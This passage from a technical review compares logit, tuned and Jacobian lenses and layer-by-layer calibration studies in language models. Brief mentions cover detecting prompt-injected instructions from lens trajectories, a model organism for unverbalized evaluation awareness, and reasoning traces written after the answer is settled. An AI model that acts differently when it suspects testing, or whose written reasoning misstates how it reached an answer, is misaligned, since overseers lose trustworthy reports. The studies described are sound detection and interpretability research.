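| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 | 100% | 25 | −2% |
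| Sequence | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 47% |
| Word change | 23 | 24 | 99.7% | 22 | 88% |
| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% | 22 | 100% |

The layer chosen with the logit lens was as good as the best one, or nearly so, for four of the five types. The layer chosen with the tuned lens was that good only for geography. Billa attributes this to the model decoding the added vector with its own unembedding, without the tuned lens's correction. Steering should then work best where the answer is already in the directions that the unembedding uses, which is what the logit lens tests for.

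Three of the tuned lens's four misses were too early, as we would expect from a lens that can show an answer before the model has put it into output form. However, these results cover only one model, and some steering vectors came from very few prompts with the chosen answer (three for analogies, four for word changes).

Billa also found that the tuned lens detects answers 2 to 5 layers earlier than the logit lens. The tuned lens may do this by correcting for drift or by predicting what later layers will compute, so earlier detection doesn't by itself show that its readout is more accurate.

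Billa also found that the logit lens's accuracy dropped sharply at the last layer in some models. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a tuned lens raised last-layer accuracy on geography from 0.2% to 57.6%. In Gemma, the tuned lens helped in the later middle of the network, raising geography accuracy at layer 22 from 26.0% to 69.8%, but it didn't fix the drop at the last layer. Billa suggests that Gemma's last layer has a genuinely different representation.

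A measurement problem seems more likely. The logit lens should reproduce the model's output at the last layer, but Gemma answered 60.1% of the geography prompts correctly while the last-layer readout was right on only 28.0%. Some libraries store the last vector after the final norm, so a lens that decodes it would apply the norm a second time. A tuned lens could undo this by dividing each entry by the norm's learned scale, and it may have learned this correction for Qwen but not for Gemma. Until someone rules this out, the anomaly is poor evidence about what the last layer does.

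### When the choice of lens hardly matters

In two other studies from 2026, switching lenses barely changed the results. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it. Li, Yang and colleagues counted a model as committed at a reasoning step if the logit lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3. They repeated the labeling with a tuned lens on four model-benchmark combinations, and the two lenses gave the same label at 99.2% of steps or more.

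Agreement this high means less if one label is rare. If each lens marked 0.4% of steps as committed, with no overlap, they would still agree on 99.2% of steps. The two lenses could also agree because both miss the same answers. Li and colleagues compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into another prompt and has the model describe what the vector encodes. The two methods agreed on only about 75% of steps, and in nearly all the rest, only Patchscopes found the answer.

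The second study, *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), asked when open models can help explain closed ones. The researchers gave five open models true-or-false questions from BoolQ, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and decoded the log-odds between "true" and "false" at each layer. They then measured the correlation between models, both for these log-odds and for the changes caused by deleting a sentence. Replacing the logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 held-out questions made no clear difference. The researchers call this check exploratory because it used one random seed and only some of the layers.

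A lens could be quite wrong about a model's confidence without affecting either study's result, because both studies use measures that many distortions don't change. With a threshold of 0.3, a step counts as committed whether the lens gives the answer a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. In the BoolQ study, the log-odds leave out every token except the two answers, and the squared correlation stays the same if a lens multiplies all of a model's log-odds by a constant or shifts them all equally toward "true".

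In the BoolQ study, the models' log-odds began to agree about halfway through the network, but the logit lens's full distribution came within 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits) of the final output only in the last one to three layers.

The choice of lens can matter even when a task has only two possible answers. Belrose and colleagues trained detectors to spot prompts containing an injected malicious instruction by how the answer probabilities changed across layers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one detector separated these prompts from normal ones almost perfectly with the tuned lens, scoring 1.00 where chance is 0.5. With the logit lens, it scored 0.61.

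They also measured the layer at which Pythia 12B's top answer stops changing, and compared this with how late in training the model learned each question. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. Both experiments depend on how the answer develops across layers, so a lens that is inaccurate in the early and middle layers can change the result even when the final answer is only yes or no.

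## Evidence from the Jacobian lens

Because researchers train the tuned lens to match the model's output, it can show an answer that the model hasn't computed yet. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which isn't trained on the output. It estimates how a change in an intermediate vector would affect the model's final state. This makes it good at finding concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers, but a poor guide to the model's confidence in the next token.

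### Averaging the effect of a nudge

Suppose we nudge the residual stream at layer $\ell$ by a tiny amount, run the remaining layers and record how the final vector moves, both at that position and at every later one. For a small enough nudge the response is linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. The lens averages this matrix over many texts and positions, and applies it before the usual decoding:

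$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

Here $t$ is the position of the nudge and $t'$ is the position where we measure its effect. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens. The Anthropic researchers averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Averaging preserves effects that a direction has across many texts, such as making the model more likely to output "basketball", and dilutes effects specific to one text.

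Yan and colleagues show that the average Jacobian equals the slope of the least-squares linear fit from intermediate to final vectors if the intermediate vectors follow a normal distribution and fully determine the final vector. Real vectors aren't normally distributed, though in Qwen3-8B the resulting error shrinks toward the last layers.

Attention also makes a fitted lens differ from the Jacobian lens, because the final vector depends on other positions too. Suppose later layers add a feature's value $x$ to a value $c$ from another position. Increasing $x$ by 1 increases the sum by 1, so the Jacobian is 1. But if $c$ usually equals $x$, a least-squares fit gives a slope of 2. A fitted lens thus includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany a feature, while the Jacobian lens includes only the feature's own effects.

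### How much late sharpening the lens includes

By default, the Anthropic lens measures effects on the output of the second-to-last layer, not the last. The researchers found that including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier, and suggest that this layer may specialize in calibrating next-token predictions. The open-model lenses in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection on Hugging Face, stop at the same point. These lenses therefore omit the last layer's effects, including those of any entropy neurons there.

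The paper doesn't analyze how the Jacobian lens treats sharpening in the other late layers, but we can partly infer this from the lens's definition. If a late layer suppresses a token in proportion to some feature of $h_\ell$, the lens includes that effect. If the layer always lowers the same tokens by the same amount, the lens doesn't include it, because changing $h_\ell$ doesn't change that amount. The tuned lens can learn such a constant effect through $b_\ell$, but the Jacobian lens has no equivalent term.

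The Jacobian lens averages slopes over contexts, so suppression that depends on the context partly averages out. Suppose a feature is equally often 1 and −1, and a late neuron lowers a token's logit by 3 times the feature's value when that value is positive and does nothing otherwise. The slope is −3 when the feature is 1 and 0 when it is −1, so the average is −1.5. Ignoring the norm, the lens lowers the logit by 1.5 when the feature is 1, although the neuron lowers it by 3, and raises the logit by 1.5 when the feature is −1, although the neuron does nothing.

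The norm in front of each MLP causes a further problem. Ignoring the norm's tiny constant, the MLP's output $F(x)$ doesn't depend on the length of the vector $x$ that enters the norm, so $F(cx) = F(x)$ for every positive $c$. Differentiating at $c=1$ gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\,x = 0$$

If we compute the Jacobian of the MLP on one text and apply it to that text's own vector, we miss everything the MLP added. Averaging in Jacobians from other texts helps, but they describe how the MLP would respond if we added a little of this vector to those texts, which may differ from what it did on the original text.

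### Comparisons with the older lenses

The Anthropic researchers compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that each require an unstated intermediate concept. One prompt requires the model to identify Mars in order to answer "red". The Jacobian lens's top token went from "color" to "Mars" to "red" as depth increased. The logit lens gave word fragments below 58% of the model's depth, but gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onward.

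The researchers scored each lens by how often the intermediate concept ranked among its top $k$ tokens at any layer, for a range of $k$. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and for passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and larger for poetry, misspellings, arithmetic and prompts in other languages. The tuned lens did worse than both.

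On the multi-step facts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the residual stream changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing either of the other two lenses' directions. This is good evidence that the Jacobian lens finds directions the model uses.

The ranking reverses when the goal is to match the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens does best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens has a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. The researchers consider this desirable, since they didn't design the lens to anticipate the output. *Silent Alarm* (2026), a study of how models recognize danger, also warns against reading the lens's distribution as a next-token prediction. We would expect a large gap between the Jacobian lens and the final output even in a model with no late sharpening.

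Most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from including effects on future tokens. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked him to write, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda points out that versions limited to the current position beat the logit lens only slightly in the scored comparisons. The advantage is therefore not evidence that the lens corrects for what late layers do to the current prediction.

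This mixing probably matters less near the output. In *J-space, open models*, Elie reports experiments that an AI agent largely ran and wrote up. In six open models, at most a quarter of a nudge's immediate effect reached the next token, and in the deepest layers only 3% to 6% did.

The comparison also helps explain why the tuned lens's early readouts often name common words. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, removing $b_\ell$ made the tuned lens's readouts almost identical to the logit lens's. The matrix therefore had almost no effect there, and the lens's better predictions came from adding the same vector, $b_\ell$, to every input. This supports the view that the common words come from the lens rather than the model, although the earlier evidence on common words came from a different model, Pythia 6.9B.

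### The last layers and the middle ones

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens shows coherent concepts from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. After that, it mostly shows the next token. In one example, the model has to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. At a position inside the word "crookedly", the top token is "orange" across a range of layers, then switches to "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. The Anthropic researchers conclude that the last few layers select and represent the output token.

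The switch doesn't show that the late layers changed the answer. The model represented "orange" internally, but "orange" may never have been a candidate for the next token.

All three lenses also converge in the last few layers, but the logit and Jacobian lenses agree there partly by construction. At the second-to-last layer, where the default Jacobian lens stops, $J_\ell$ is exactly the identity, so the two lenses are the same and their agreement isn't evidence that the last layer does little.

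The kurtosis of the lens's logits drops near the end of the network, but this doesn't show a loss of confidence, because kurtosis doesn't depend on the logits' scale. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the boundary between the middle and last layers partly after seeing the results.

### Correcting noisy gradients

Several researchers have tried to make the readouts cleaner. The post *R-lens* changes how software computes the derivatives but not how the model runs. One change treats the divisor in each norm as constant, which avoids the zero derivative described above. Another halves the derivative through gated neurons, which multiply two numbers together. If those numbers are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but raising both by 1% raises the product by about 2%, so extrapolating from the full derivative would give 12.

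The R-lens found intermediate concepts more often than the Jacobian lens in every model tested except the smallest model of each of two types, and its advantage grew with model size. For a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2 and the Jacobian lens found it at layer 14.

These changes may also help with late suppression, although the post doesn't test this. If a gated MLP has no bias terms, the matrix computed for a single text with the modified derivatives should reproduce what the MLP adds on that text, including any suppression. Averaging the matrices over texts would still blur the MLP's contribution.

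Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens, which builds on the R-lens, as an early result in *Circuits Updates*. The J++ lens groups each layer's vectors into clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each cluster and combines these averages using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters whose noisy gradients produce poor readouts. The J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier version. But it still uses one matrix per layer, so it can't apply suppression in only some contexts. It also loses any late effects that occur only in the discarded clusters.

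Yan and colleagues also got better readouts by keeping only the 10% to 20% of positions where a nudge had the largest effects. Both results suggest that weighting all positions equally is a weakness of the original lens.

### Independent tests and criticism

Nanda and two co-workers partly replicated the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens built from 25 texts. The tests with other languages and misspellings worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities. On multi-step facts, replacing the direction for the final answer always worked better than replacing the one for the intermediate concept. Nanda expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses about a model but less useful for confirming them.

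*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found only small differences between the Jacobian and logit lenses in Minerva-7B. The study counted the prompts on which each lens detected a token that the model had suppressed:

| Share of the model's depth | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 |
| 35–61% | 23 | 20 |
| 61–94% | 25 | 21 |
| 94–100% | 17 | 15 |

The drop in the last band could mean that late layers remove candidates the model won't output. However, that band covers far fewer layers than the others, so each lens may also have had fewer chances to detect a token.

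*J-Lens*, a post by a self-described beginner, reports the most negative result, from tests on GPT-2 Small and Medium. The Jacobian lens ranked the model's top next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. This matches Anthropic's finding that the Jacobian lens predicts the next token poorly. It also did worse than the logit lens on tokens up to five positions ahead, which is a more serious problem because it should have an advantage there. The experiment was small, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the results may not apply to larger models.

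The Anthropic paper credits earlier work with averaging Jacobians to study factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. A commenter on Nanda's review describes another approach that computes a separate set of matrices for each input and reproduces the model's computation exactly. Those matrices would include context-dependent suppression, but they can't serve as a single lens for all texts.

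### Measuring confidence

*U-Space* comes closest to using the Jacobian lens to measure confidence. It uses the lens to find residual-stream directions for words that express doubt or certainty, grouped into ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. It measures how closely the model's state aligns with these directions at the end of its written reasoning, then multiplies that alignment by the average entropy of the model's output over the reasoning.

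Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, this score separated right answers from wrong ones better than established methods. Pushing the model's state along the directions also made the model hesitate on simple questions, which suggests the directions affect its behavior. But the entropy comes from the final output, so the method doesn't test whether the lens's own probabilities are reliable. A score can also rank answers well without being a calibrated probability.

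*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the lens's probabilities to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. It adds up the probabilities of words related to testing, takes the logarithm, and averages the result over layers 24 to 58. This score measures how strongly the lens reads out a topic, not how likely the model's next token is to be right.

No published study seems to have checked whether the confidence of Jacobian-lens readouts matches their accuracy. The Anthropic researchers measured the readouts' entropy at each layer, but compared it with the model's output rather than with correct answers. They also built versions of the lens with and without the last layer. Comparing the confidence of those two versions would help isolate the last layer's average linear effect. The published comparison covers only how well the versions find concepts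 and how much removing their directions changes the output.

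## Evidence from calibration measured layer by layer

Checking whether a readout is well calibrated requires the correct answers, so comparing it with the model's final output isn't enough. A few studies have measured calibration at every layer on questions with known answers. The most detailed one found that the last layers make models less confident, which looks like the opposite of sharpening.

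### Confidence falls after accuracy levels off

Joshi and colleagues applied the logit lens to Phi-2, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, mainly on MMLU, which they split into four subject groups of about 3,000 to 4,700 questions each. Each prompt lists four options and ends with "Answer:". At that position, they read the probabilities of the four letters from each layer, apparently rescaled to sum to 1. They used the highest probability as the layer's confidence and compared it with whether that letter was correct.

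The table shows Phi-2's results on science and math questions. Its 32 layers are numbered from 0 to 31.

| Layer | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 21.4% | 96.3% | 74.9% |
| 23 | 32.2% | 75.9% | 43.7% |
| 26 | 43.6% | 72.5% | 28.9% |
| 28 | 44.2% | 77.2% | 33.0% |
| 29 | 43.9% | 71.6% | 27.7% |
| 30 | 45.2% | 67.6% | 22.4% |
| 31 | 44.6% | 50.4% | 5.9% |

Accuracy starts to rise after layer 22 and levels off by about layer 26. ECE rises slightly until layer 28 and then falls steeply. Joshi and colleagues call this fall a "confidence correction phase" and describe the layers before it as a temporary phase of overconfidence. But ECE is only 4 points higher at layer 28 than at layer 26, and the readout was far more overconfident at layer 21. The fall is the clearer result, with average confidence dropping by 27 points over the last three layers while accuracy barely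 changes. The last layer alone accounts for about 60% of the drop in ECE.

ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The two are equal only if no bin is underconfident while another is overconfident. In the table they match almost exactly at every layer, so these readouts are overconfident at practically all levels of confidence. A correction that flattened all of them could remove much of the error.

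Accuracy can stay steady even when individual answers change. If the last layers turned 5% of the answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy would be the same. Joshi and colleagues don't report how often the top letter at layer 28 matches the final one.

The other models, which also have 32 layers, follow a similar pattern:

| Model | Accuracy rises from | Accuracy levels off | ECE rises during | ECE at the last layer, by subject group |
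|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | layer 22 | layers 25–26 | layers 26–28 | 2.6% to 8.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | layer 15 | layer 17 | layers 25–28 | 1.6% to 2.8% |
| Mistral 7B | layers 16–17 | layer 24 | layers 24–28 | 2.6% to 7.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | layer 24 | layer 27 | layers 25–27 | 2.5% to 7.7% |

(The 8.5% for Phi-2 is for humanities questions. Another plot in the paper gives 3.5% for the same model and subject group.)

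Llama 3 provides the best evidence that confidence and accuracy change separately, because its accuracy levels off about eight layers before its ECE starts to rise. In all four models, ECE begins to fall at about layer 28, although accuracy levels off anywhere from layer 17 to layer 27. The change in confidence therefore seems to depend on how close a layer is to the output rather than on when accuracy levels off.

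The pattern is less clear outside MMLU. On four two-option tasks, Phi-2's accuracy keeps rising through the late layers, which makes it hard to isolate a change in calibration. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the readouts are underconfident, especially in earlier layers.

### The calibration direction

Joshi and colleagues also looked for a direction in the residual stream that controls Phi-2's confidence. They took what each of the last three layers adds, scaled each addition to length 1, and averaged them:

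$$\hat c = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=29}^{31}\frac{h_i - h_{i-1}}{\lVert h_i - h_{i-1}\rVert}$$

They then added a small multiple of $\hat c$ to the residual stream and measured calibration again. ECE fell without a loss of accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA. (The paper's appendix gives a different account of the method, in which linear probes find the direction.)

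The researchers interpret this as weak evidence for a subspace that regulates confidence. A simpler explanation is that $\hat c$, the average direction of the last three layers' output, partly makes up for the layers a lens skips. Adding it to an earlier vector has some of the same effect as the tuned lens's $b_\ell$. We would expect this to bring the readout closer to the final output, which is better calibrated, even if no direction is dedicated to calibration.

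Adding almost any vector might also improve the calibration of an overconfident readout. If the added vector has little direct effect on the logits, the final norm still shrinks them, which flattens the probabilities. Adding random vectors of the same length would test this, but the paper doesn't seem to include that control. Flattening alone wouldn't explain the improvement on TruthfulQA if the readouts there were already underconfident.

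Similar directions extracted from three other models (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B) gave inconsistent results, although all three had the same late fall in ECE. The average output of the last three layers therefore doesn't generally capture whatever causes that fall.

### Truncating the unembedding

Joshi and colleagues tested whether Phi-2 regulates confidence as entropy neurons do, through directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. They removed the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of the unembedding's singular values. Accuracy barely changed. ECE rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others, while the error in the worst confidence bin changed more. They conclude that these directions play a supporting role.

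But this test would probably miss entropy neurons, because they act through the final norm. Truncating the unembedding takes effect after the norm and removes only directions that contributed almost nothing to the logits. In the earlier example with 3 useful units and 4 ignored ones, the logits are (3, 1.8, 0) whether or not the unembedding's tiny response to the ignored direction is set to zero. Removing the 4 ignored units before the norm would give (5, 3, 0). A better test would remove those directions from the residual stream before the norm and leave the unembedding unchanged.

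### Can late layers sharpen and correct overconfidence?

If late layers sharpen the model's predictions, an early readout should be less confident than the final output, but Phi-2's early readouts on MMLU are more confident. Both findings could be right, for any of several reasons.

Studies that plot entropy usually measure confidence over the whole vocabulary, while Joshi and colleagues measure it over only four letters. Suppose a readout gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.08, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, and spreads the other 0.9 evenly over 1,000 tokens. The final output gives the letters 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.12. The late layers have sharpened the full distribution by moving probability from the other tokens to the letters, and entropy falls from 9.5 to 1.8 bits. But once the letters are rescaled to sum to 1, confidence in A falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

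MMLU questions are also harder than most next-token predictions. Phi-2 gets fewer than half of the science and math questions right, so its confidence on them must be fairly low if it is calibrated. Much ordinary text is predictable, and late layers could sharpen those predictions while flattening the ones the model often gets wrong. An average over ordinary text would then show sharpening, while a benchmark of hard questions would show flattening. Running both measurements on the same model, with text grouped by how often the model is right, would show whether this happens.

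Late suppression could lower confidence directly, because suppression neurons sometimes act on the leading token, and Phi models have an unusually high density of these neurons near the final layer. Scaling down the logits would also be enough. If the other three answer letters share the remaining probability equally, multiplying the logits by about 0.48 reduces a confidence of 0.77 to 0.50. Researchers could remove late suppression neurons and entropy neurons from Phi-2 in turn and check which removal keeps its MMLU confidence high.

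The result may not hold for chat models either. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to compare Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version on MMLU. When both versions chose the same answer, their intermediate predictions were similar, but the tuned version's final confidence was inflated. ECE was 10.8% for the tuned Llama, 16.7% for tuned Qwen 2.5 14B and 23.8% for tuned Gemma 3 27B. Joshi and colleagues seem to have used base models, which haven't been instruction-tuned and are often better calibrated.

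### How much of the overconfidence comes from the lens?

At layer 21, Phi-2's readout has 96% confidence but 21.4% accuracy, which is worse than random guessing. The model itself seems unlikely to be that confident in an answer it hasn't yet computed. The logit lens may instead rank the same letter first on almost every question, because the vector isn't yet in a form the unembedding can decode correctly. Accuracy is also 21.4% at layer 20, as we might expect if the same letter ranked first at both layers and was correct about a fifth of the time. Counting how often each letter ranks first would show whether this is happening.

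The lens is more accurate by layer 28, but the same problem could still inflate its confidence. If so, the fall in ECE near the output partly reflects late layers moving the prediction into directions the unembedding uses. Only the last layer's ECE is certain to be unaffected, because there the lens gives the model's actual output.

Joshi and colleagues didn't use a trained lens as a control. They see the lack of training as an advantage because a classifier trained on the answers could add information that the model doesn't use. However, a tuned lens learns from the model's outputs and needs no answer labels. If its readouts at layer 28 were also overconfident, the case for a real correction would be much stronger. If they weren't, that wouldn't settle whether the correction is real, because a tuned lens can learn the effects of the later layers.

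In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) applied the tuned lens to Llama 3 8B and also calculated probabilities over the answer letters alone. They found that the final answer's probability rises abruptly at some depth and then stays well above the other letters'. They don't describe a late drop in confidence like the one the logit-lens results imply. This suggests the logit lens contributes to the earlier overconfidence, but the evidence is indirect because they averaged over 11 datasets and didn't measure ECE.

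### Better calibration before the last layer in other languages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, found that the last layer is often not the best calibrated when questions aren't in English. They tested eight model families on multiple-choice questions in over 100 languages. On MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU, Llama 3's ECE at the last layer was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in 14 other languages.

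In English, calibration improved steadily with depth and was best at the last layer. For most other languages it was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3 and layer 26 of 32 in Aya, a multilingual model. The researchers suggest that the middle layers represent meaning in a way shared across languages, and that the last layers then adapt the output to English-dominated training.

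These figures can't be compared directly with those for Phi-2. Zhou and colleagues measured the probability each layer gave the model's final answer and compared it with whether that answer was correct, so accuracy is the same at every layer and only confidence varies. Their formula also uses probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and an early readout may give the answer letter almost no probability. Such a readout is underconfident, so its ECE is close to the model's accuracy. ECE falls as the letter gains probability.

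Late layers can appear to correct underconfidence when the readout covers the whole vocabulary and overconfidence when it covers only four letters. This may explain why Zhou and colleagues found steady improvement while Joshi and colleagues found a temporary rise in ECE, even though both tested a Llama 3 model in English.

By this measure, any model that ends up overconfident will also probably look best calibrated before its final layer. Aya's average confidence on MMMLU is 77%, but its accuracy is 49%. If the answer's probability starts near zero and rises to 77%, it has to pass 49% on the way. Average confidence matches accuracy around that point, even if that layer has no better information about which answers are right.

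Llama 3's results are harder to explain this way. Its average confidence, 36%, is below its accuracy of 43%. Moving from the last layer to the best single layer also raised its AUROC from 64% to 71% on held-out questions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Rescaling the confidences without changing their order doesn't affect it, so the earlier layer separated right answers from wrong ones better. In Aya, the same move lowered AUROC from 68% to 67%.

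Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when Llama 3 worked through math problems step by step. In Bengali, the best layer had an ECE of 1.6%, compared with 66.0% at the last layer. But Llama 3 solved only 18% of the Bengali problems, so a layer that always gave a confidence of about 18% would have had a similarly low ECE. The researchers also selected the best layer after seeing its ECE. On held-out problems, choosing a layer separately for each language lowered the average ECE for languages other than English from 38.4% to 19.3%, but raised it for English from 14.8% to 18.1%.

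### Wrong answers settle only slightly later

If a model needs more layers to settle on an answer when it is uncertain, the layer at which the answer settles could help identify mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this in five Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models. For each question, they found the layer from which the tuned lens's top letter consistently matched the final answer, and compared this depth with whether that answer was correct.

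The probability of the final answer rose at about the same depth for right and wrong answers, but ended up lower for wrong ones. Wrong answers tended to settle later, though the correlation was usually weak. In the paper's table, 81 of 85 correlations (95%) are positive and 58 (68%) are below 0.3, while the text gives 97% and 80%. At a correlation of 0.3, depth accounts for only 9% of the variation in correctness.

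Kim and colleagues treat wrong answers as a sign of uncertainty, but a model can be wrong with high confidence or right by luck. Their result about errors doesn't show whether any layer's confidence matches its accuracy. The tuned lens may also hide some late decisions by predicting them from earlier vectors.

### The risk for early exit

Early exit saves computation by stopping partway through the network once a readout is confident enough. Joshi and colleagues warn that an intermediate layer can be nearly as accurate as the last one and still have unreliable confidence. At layer 21 of Phi-2, confidence on the science questions averages 96.3%, so it must be above 90% on at least 63% of them. If the model stopped on all of those, it would answer at most a third of them correctly. These confidences are calculated over only the four answer letters, and a rule that used the whole vocabulary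 would probably stop less often.

*SpecBound* (2026) addresses a similar problem in text generation. It uses early layers to draft tokens and finds that their readouts sometimes have high confidence in the wrong token. To correct for this, it divides the logits by a temperature that is higher in shallow layers, and exits early when the top probability passes a fixed threshold. With logits of (5, 3, 0), for example, a temperature of 2 lowers the top probability from 0.88 to 0.69, below a threshold of 0.8. This reduces bad early exits, but it doesn't show that the adjusted probabilities are calibrated.

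Even a readout that is usually right can fail when a model generates text from it. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) generated every token from layer 12 of a 24-layer model. Perplexity rose from 1.70 to 178, or from about 0.8 to 7.5 bits per token, and the text stayed coherent for a median of about eight tokens. If errors were independent, a readout that produced an acceptable token 92% of the time would give this median, since $0.92^8$ is about 0.5. Each bad token also becomes part of the context for the next prediction.

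Refitting the readout on 2,494 positions from the model's own degraded output didn't solve the problem. The paper concludes that early exit needs a way to fall back on the full network, which limits how much time it can save. Calibration on single-token questions is therefore not enough to show that a layer is safe to generate from.

### Corrections and confidence scores

Confidence scores can use inner layers without stopping the model early. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) estimated whether a model's tool call (a command to outside software) was correct. They used the logit lens to decode the whole call from every layer and measured how similar each result was to the final output. A small classifier combined these similarities with the model's own confidence. They trained it on 1,500 labeled examples, counting a call as correct only if it exactly matched the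 reference.

For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this reduced a smoothed version of ECE from 18.4% to about 4%, but recalibrating the final confidence without the inner layers did equally well. The inner layers were more useful for deciding whether to make the call. This was measured with a score, averaged over different levels of risk, that rewards correct calls, penalizes wrong ones, and is zero if no calls are made. The best version of the method scored 0.144, compared with 0.118 for the best recalibrated baseline.

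Subramani and colleagues got worse results in early tests when they compared the layers' probability distributions instead of their decoded text. The text depends only on each layer's top tokens, so a lens that gets the confidence wrong but the ranking right doesn't change the text. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2026) have the model rate its own answer and combine the ratings decoded from several intermediate layers. They report better calibration than existing methods.

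Zhou and colleagues tested the most direct corrections, using labeled questions to choose layers and fit temperatures. Their method LACE averages the layers that are better calibrated than the last one in each language. The table gives the ECE on held-out MMMLU questions:

| Readout | Llama 3 | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4% | 24.4% |
| Last layer, one temperature for all languages | 23.4% | 15.4% |
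| Best single layer | 14.3% | 17.6% |
| Best single layer, one temperature for all languages | 13.7% | 9.3% |
| LACE | 6.0% | 11.4% |
| LACE, one temperature per language | 4.3% | 4.9% |

A single temperature helped Aya, which is overconfident in every language tested, but not Llama 3. Llama 3's average confidence is only 7 points below its accuracy, yet its ECE is 22%, so it must be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others, and one temperature can't correct both. The comparison also favors LACE because it can adjust to each language, while the last layer gets the same temperature for all of them. Fitting a separate temperature to the last layer for each language would show how much of LACE's advantage comes from the inner layers.

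Luo and colleagues learn a temperature without labeled answers by matching the tuned model to its base version, both in final confidence and in how prediction strength varies across later layers. This cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 10.8% to 2.9% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 23.8% to 5.2% in Gemma 3 27B. The temperature corrects the model's final output but doesn't calibrate the intermediate readouts.

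Researchers have tested temperatures on the last layer, on one selected inner layer and on averages of several layers, and *SpecBound* varies the temperature with depth. None of these studies seems to fit a separate temperature to every layer and report how much calibration error remains. Doing this for Phi-2 would show how much of its overconfidence in early layers comes from the logits being scaled wrongly.
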